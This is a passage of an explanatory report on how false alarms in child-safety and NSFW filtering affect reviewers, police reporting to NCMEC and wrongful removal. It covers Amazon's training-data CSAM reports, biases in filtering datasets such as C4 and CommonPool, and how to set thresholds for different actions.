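Hash matching also reduces reviewers' work. Companies sent NCMEC 55.7 million images and videos in 2025, of which 21.2 million (38%) were unique. NCMEC's systems recognise copies of files that staff have already labelled, so analysts can spend more time on new material.

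To protect their staff, some companies report matches that nobody has viewed, but this can slow an investigation. Federal appeals courts ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a government body or agent, and in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file if the company didn't view it first. NCMEC therefore can't open such files, and police often seek a warrant for a file that may turn out to be an old meme.

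The number of false alarms also affects how many people must do this work. In the example above, adding the specialised detector would cut the items reviewers see from about 100,000 to 2,100. Most of the items it removes would be harmless, so exposure to abuse would fall much less than the workload.

### What happens when reports arrive faster than people can read them

A company that finds apparent CSAM in the US must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes reports to the police. Grossman and colleagues found that people throughout this system value it highly and that it leads to arrests and the rescue of children. They also found that officers have far more reports than they can investigate. One detective on a regional task force may be responsible for 2,000 a year, and one local officer for 240, some of which need several search warrants.

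Automated tools can quickly flag more material than people can review. One company switched on PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, and within 90 minutes had more matches than its small team could review in eight months. Many of the matches were false. Hash matching usually makes few mistakes, but a platform that has never scanned its files may hold years of unreviewed material.

The law also encourages companies to report too much. If a company decides that a person in an explicit image is an adult, and that person turns out to be 17, the company may have broken the law. One employee mentioned a possible fine of $300,000. An unnecessary report has little effect on the company, because police officers do the extra work.

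Incomplete reports add to the difficulty caused by volume. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* lists what makes a report useful: information about the suspect (especially the internet address used for the upload), information about the victim, the time, and the file or conversation itself. Many companies leave important fields empty. In early 2024, the reporting form also had no structured field for chats, which made grooming harder to report than images.

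NCMEC avoids giving companies written advice on which fields matter most, because a defence lawyer could argue that the company had searched on the government's behalf. The Stanford researchers recommended that a different non-profit publish this advice. Pfefferkorn (2024) notes in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that there had already been several important improvements by July 2024.

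According to NCMEC, more than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 still didn't contain enough information to work out where the offence had happened. These reports make it harder to find the ones that are urgent or involve a child in imminent danger. NCMEC identified about 53,000 of those, or roughly one in 400 reports.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scanned billions of publicly available images and videos in 2025 before using them to train AI models. Amazon says it removed 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM from the data and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of them. The company retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%.

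Precision was therefore 0.4%, or one real case in about 250 reports. If Amazon scanned even two billion files, the tool wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800 of them. Precision was still low because abuse images were so rare in the data that false alarms far outnumbered real cases.

The tool was also not a general classifier. It compared files with a database of known abuse material, and an Amazon spokesperson said the company had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star. With a loose enough threshold, perceptual hashing will match many unrelated pictures.

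The review overturned earlier accounts of these reports. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* described all 380,000 reports that Amazon had filed in the first half of 2025 as matches with known CSAM, as Bloomberg had. She was correcting newspapers and politicians who had taken the reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI". None of the reports involved AI-generated material, and it later emerged that very few involved abuse.

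Investigators could use almost nothing in the original reports. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the file, its hash, or any information about where Amazon had found it. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her team had clearly told Amazon the reports were "inactionable". Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But NCMEC said it learned of the false alarms only in January 2026, after receiving them for a year.

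Other companies showed that reports from training data can be useful. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM that other companies found in training data in 2025. McNulty said these companies sent far fewer AI-related reports and included details NCMEC could pass to the police. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the 4,376 confirmed files, which can help NCMEC get them taken down. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

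Amazon's loose threshold was reasonable for cleaning training data. Removing a million harmless files out of billions would hardly affect a model, while leaving in abuse images could do serious harm. Amazon's mistake was using the same threshold for reports to NCMEC. At ten seconds a file, people could have checked all 1.1 million flags in about 3,050 hours, less than two years of work for one person. Amazon's photo storage service already has people check matches before reporting them, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025.

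### Wrongful removal

A false alarm on a platform can silence someone. At a 1% false alarm rate, a filter that deleted everything it flagged would remove about 100,000 of every 10 million harmless posts. Some groups would probably lose a far larger share of their posts than others. If one group wrote 5% of the harmless posts, and the filter wrongly flagged 3% of theirs and 0.9% of everyone else's, the overall rate would still be about 1%.

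Nudity filters can remove health information. In 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian post that used photographs to show symptoms of breast cancer. The company's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, later ruled that the removal was wrong. A lower threshold would flag more such pictures, because a medical photograph may show as much nudity as a pornographic one.

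Word lists cause similar losses in text, because a page about gay history may contain the same blocked words as a pornographic one. The 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that the dataset's blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including text in African American English.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) measured which people are excluded when a filter selects images. The study used 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, the web collection behind a research benchmark called DataComp. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image, and keeps the best 30%. This is a quality filter, not a safety filter, so the study can't show how many harmless items an NSFW filter removes.

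The CLIP filter still treated groups differently. It removed captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" much more often than captions with other identity words, and it kept a smaller share of material from non-Western websites. In a sample of about 11,000 single-face images, pictures of people whom software had labelled male outnumbered pictures of those labelled female by 42% before filtering and 64% after. Hong and colleagues call this worsening of an existing imbalance "exclusion amplification".

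The labels came from software that can misjudge gender and age, and the study doesn't prove that CLIP reacted to identity itself. Websites about some groups may have worse captions, but whatever the cause, the people are missing from the training data.

An operator can test a safety filter the same way, by running it on harmless material from or about different groups and comparing the false alarm rates. Leu and colleagues did this with LAION's NSFW detector and found that it wrongly flagged women far more often than men.

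A filter that removes more harmless material can still miss harmful material. CommonPool's builders had already applied an NSFW filter. In a random sample of about 400,000 entries, Hong and colleagues checked the captions of about 4,100 from websites that an outside service had classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. They found 211 sexually explicit captions. The same rate across the full collection of 12.8 billion entries would mean about 6.8 million. The check covered only English text from websites in that one class.

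### When more false alarms are worth it

Many people who work on severe harms would reply that a false alarm is a small price for finding an abused child or preventing an attack. The argument is sound when the only cost is a reviewer's time. If p is the chance that a flagged item is truly harmful, acting on the flag is worthwhile when:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as wasting ten seconds of a reviewer's time. Any item with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful is then worth reviewing. Flags from the general filter in the example easily meet this threshold, since about 1 in 1,000 of them is correct.

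The same flags can't justify a more drastic action. If closing an innocent person's account and reporting them to the police is 100 times as bad as wasting a reviewer's time, p has to be above about 1%. It is only 0.1% with the general filter alone, and about 4% with the filter and specialised detector together. An operator therefore needs a separate threshold for each action. Most people would want p to be much higher than 4% before a police report, which is a good reason to have an expert confirm the item first.

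The reply also fails when there are too few reviewers. Suppose they can read only 20,000 of the filter's 100,000 flags before the evidence expires. If the flags arrive in no useful order, the reviewers will find about 19 of the 95 harmful items. A stricter threshold that produced 20,000 flags and caught 70 harmful items would have lower recall, but the reviewers would find all 70. Sorting the flags with a specialised detector would be better still, because the operator could keep the low threshold and have people read the most likely cases first.

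False alarms can also harm the people the system is meant to protect. For example, a filter may remove abuse survivors' frank discussion of what happened to them. In such cases, flagged content should first go to a private review.

Finally, lowering the threshold may catch very little extra harm if the filter measures the wrong thing. Suppose 30 of the 100 harmful items are calm threats, which a toxicity filter scores no higher than ordinary conversation. A threshold low enough to flag 5% of ordinary posts would catch only one or two of the 30 and produce about 500,000 false alarms. The operator would do better to have reviewers check user reports, or posts flagged by a detector that can recognise calm threats.
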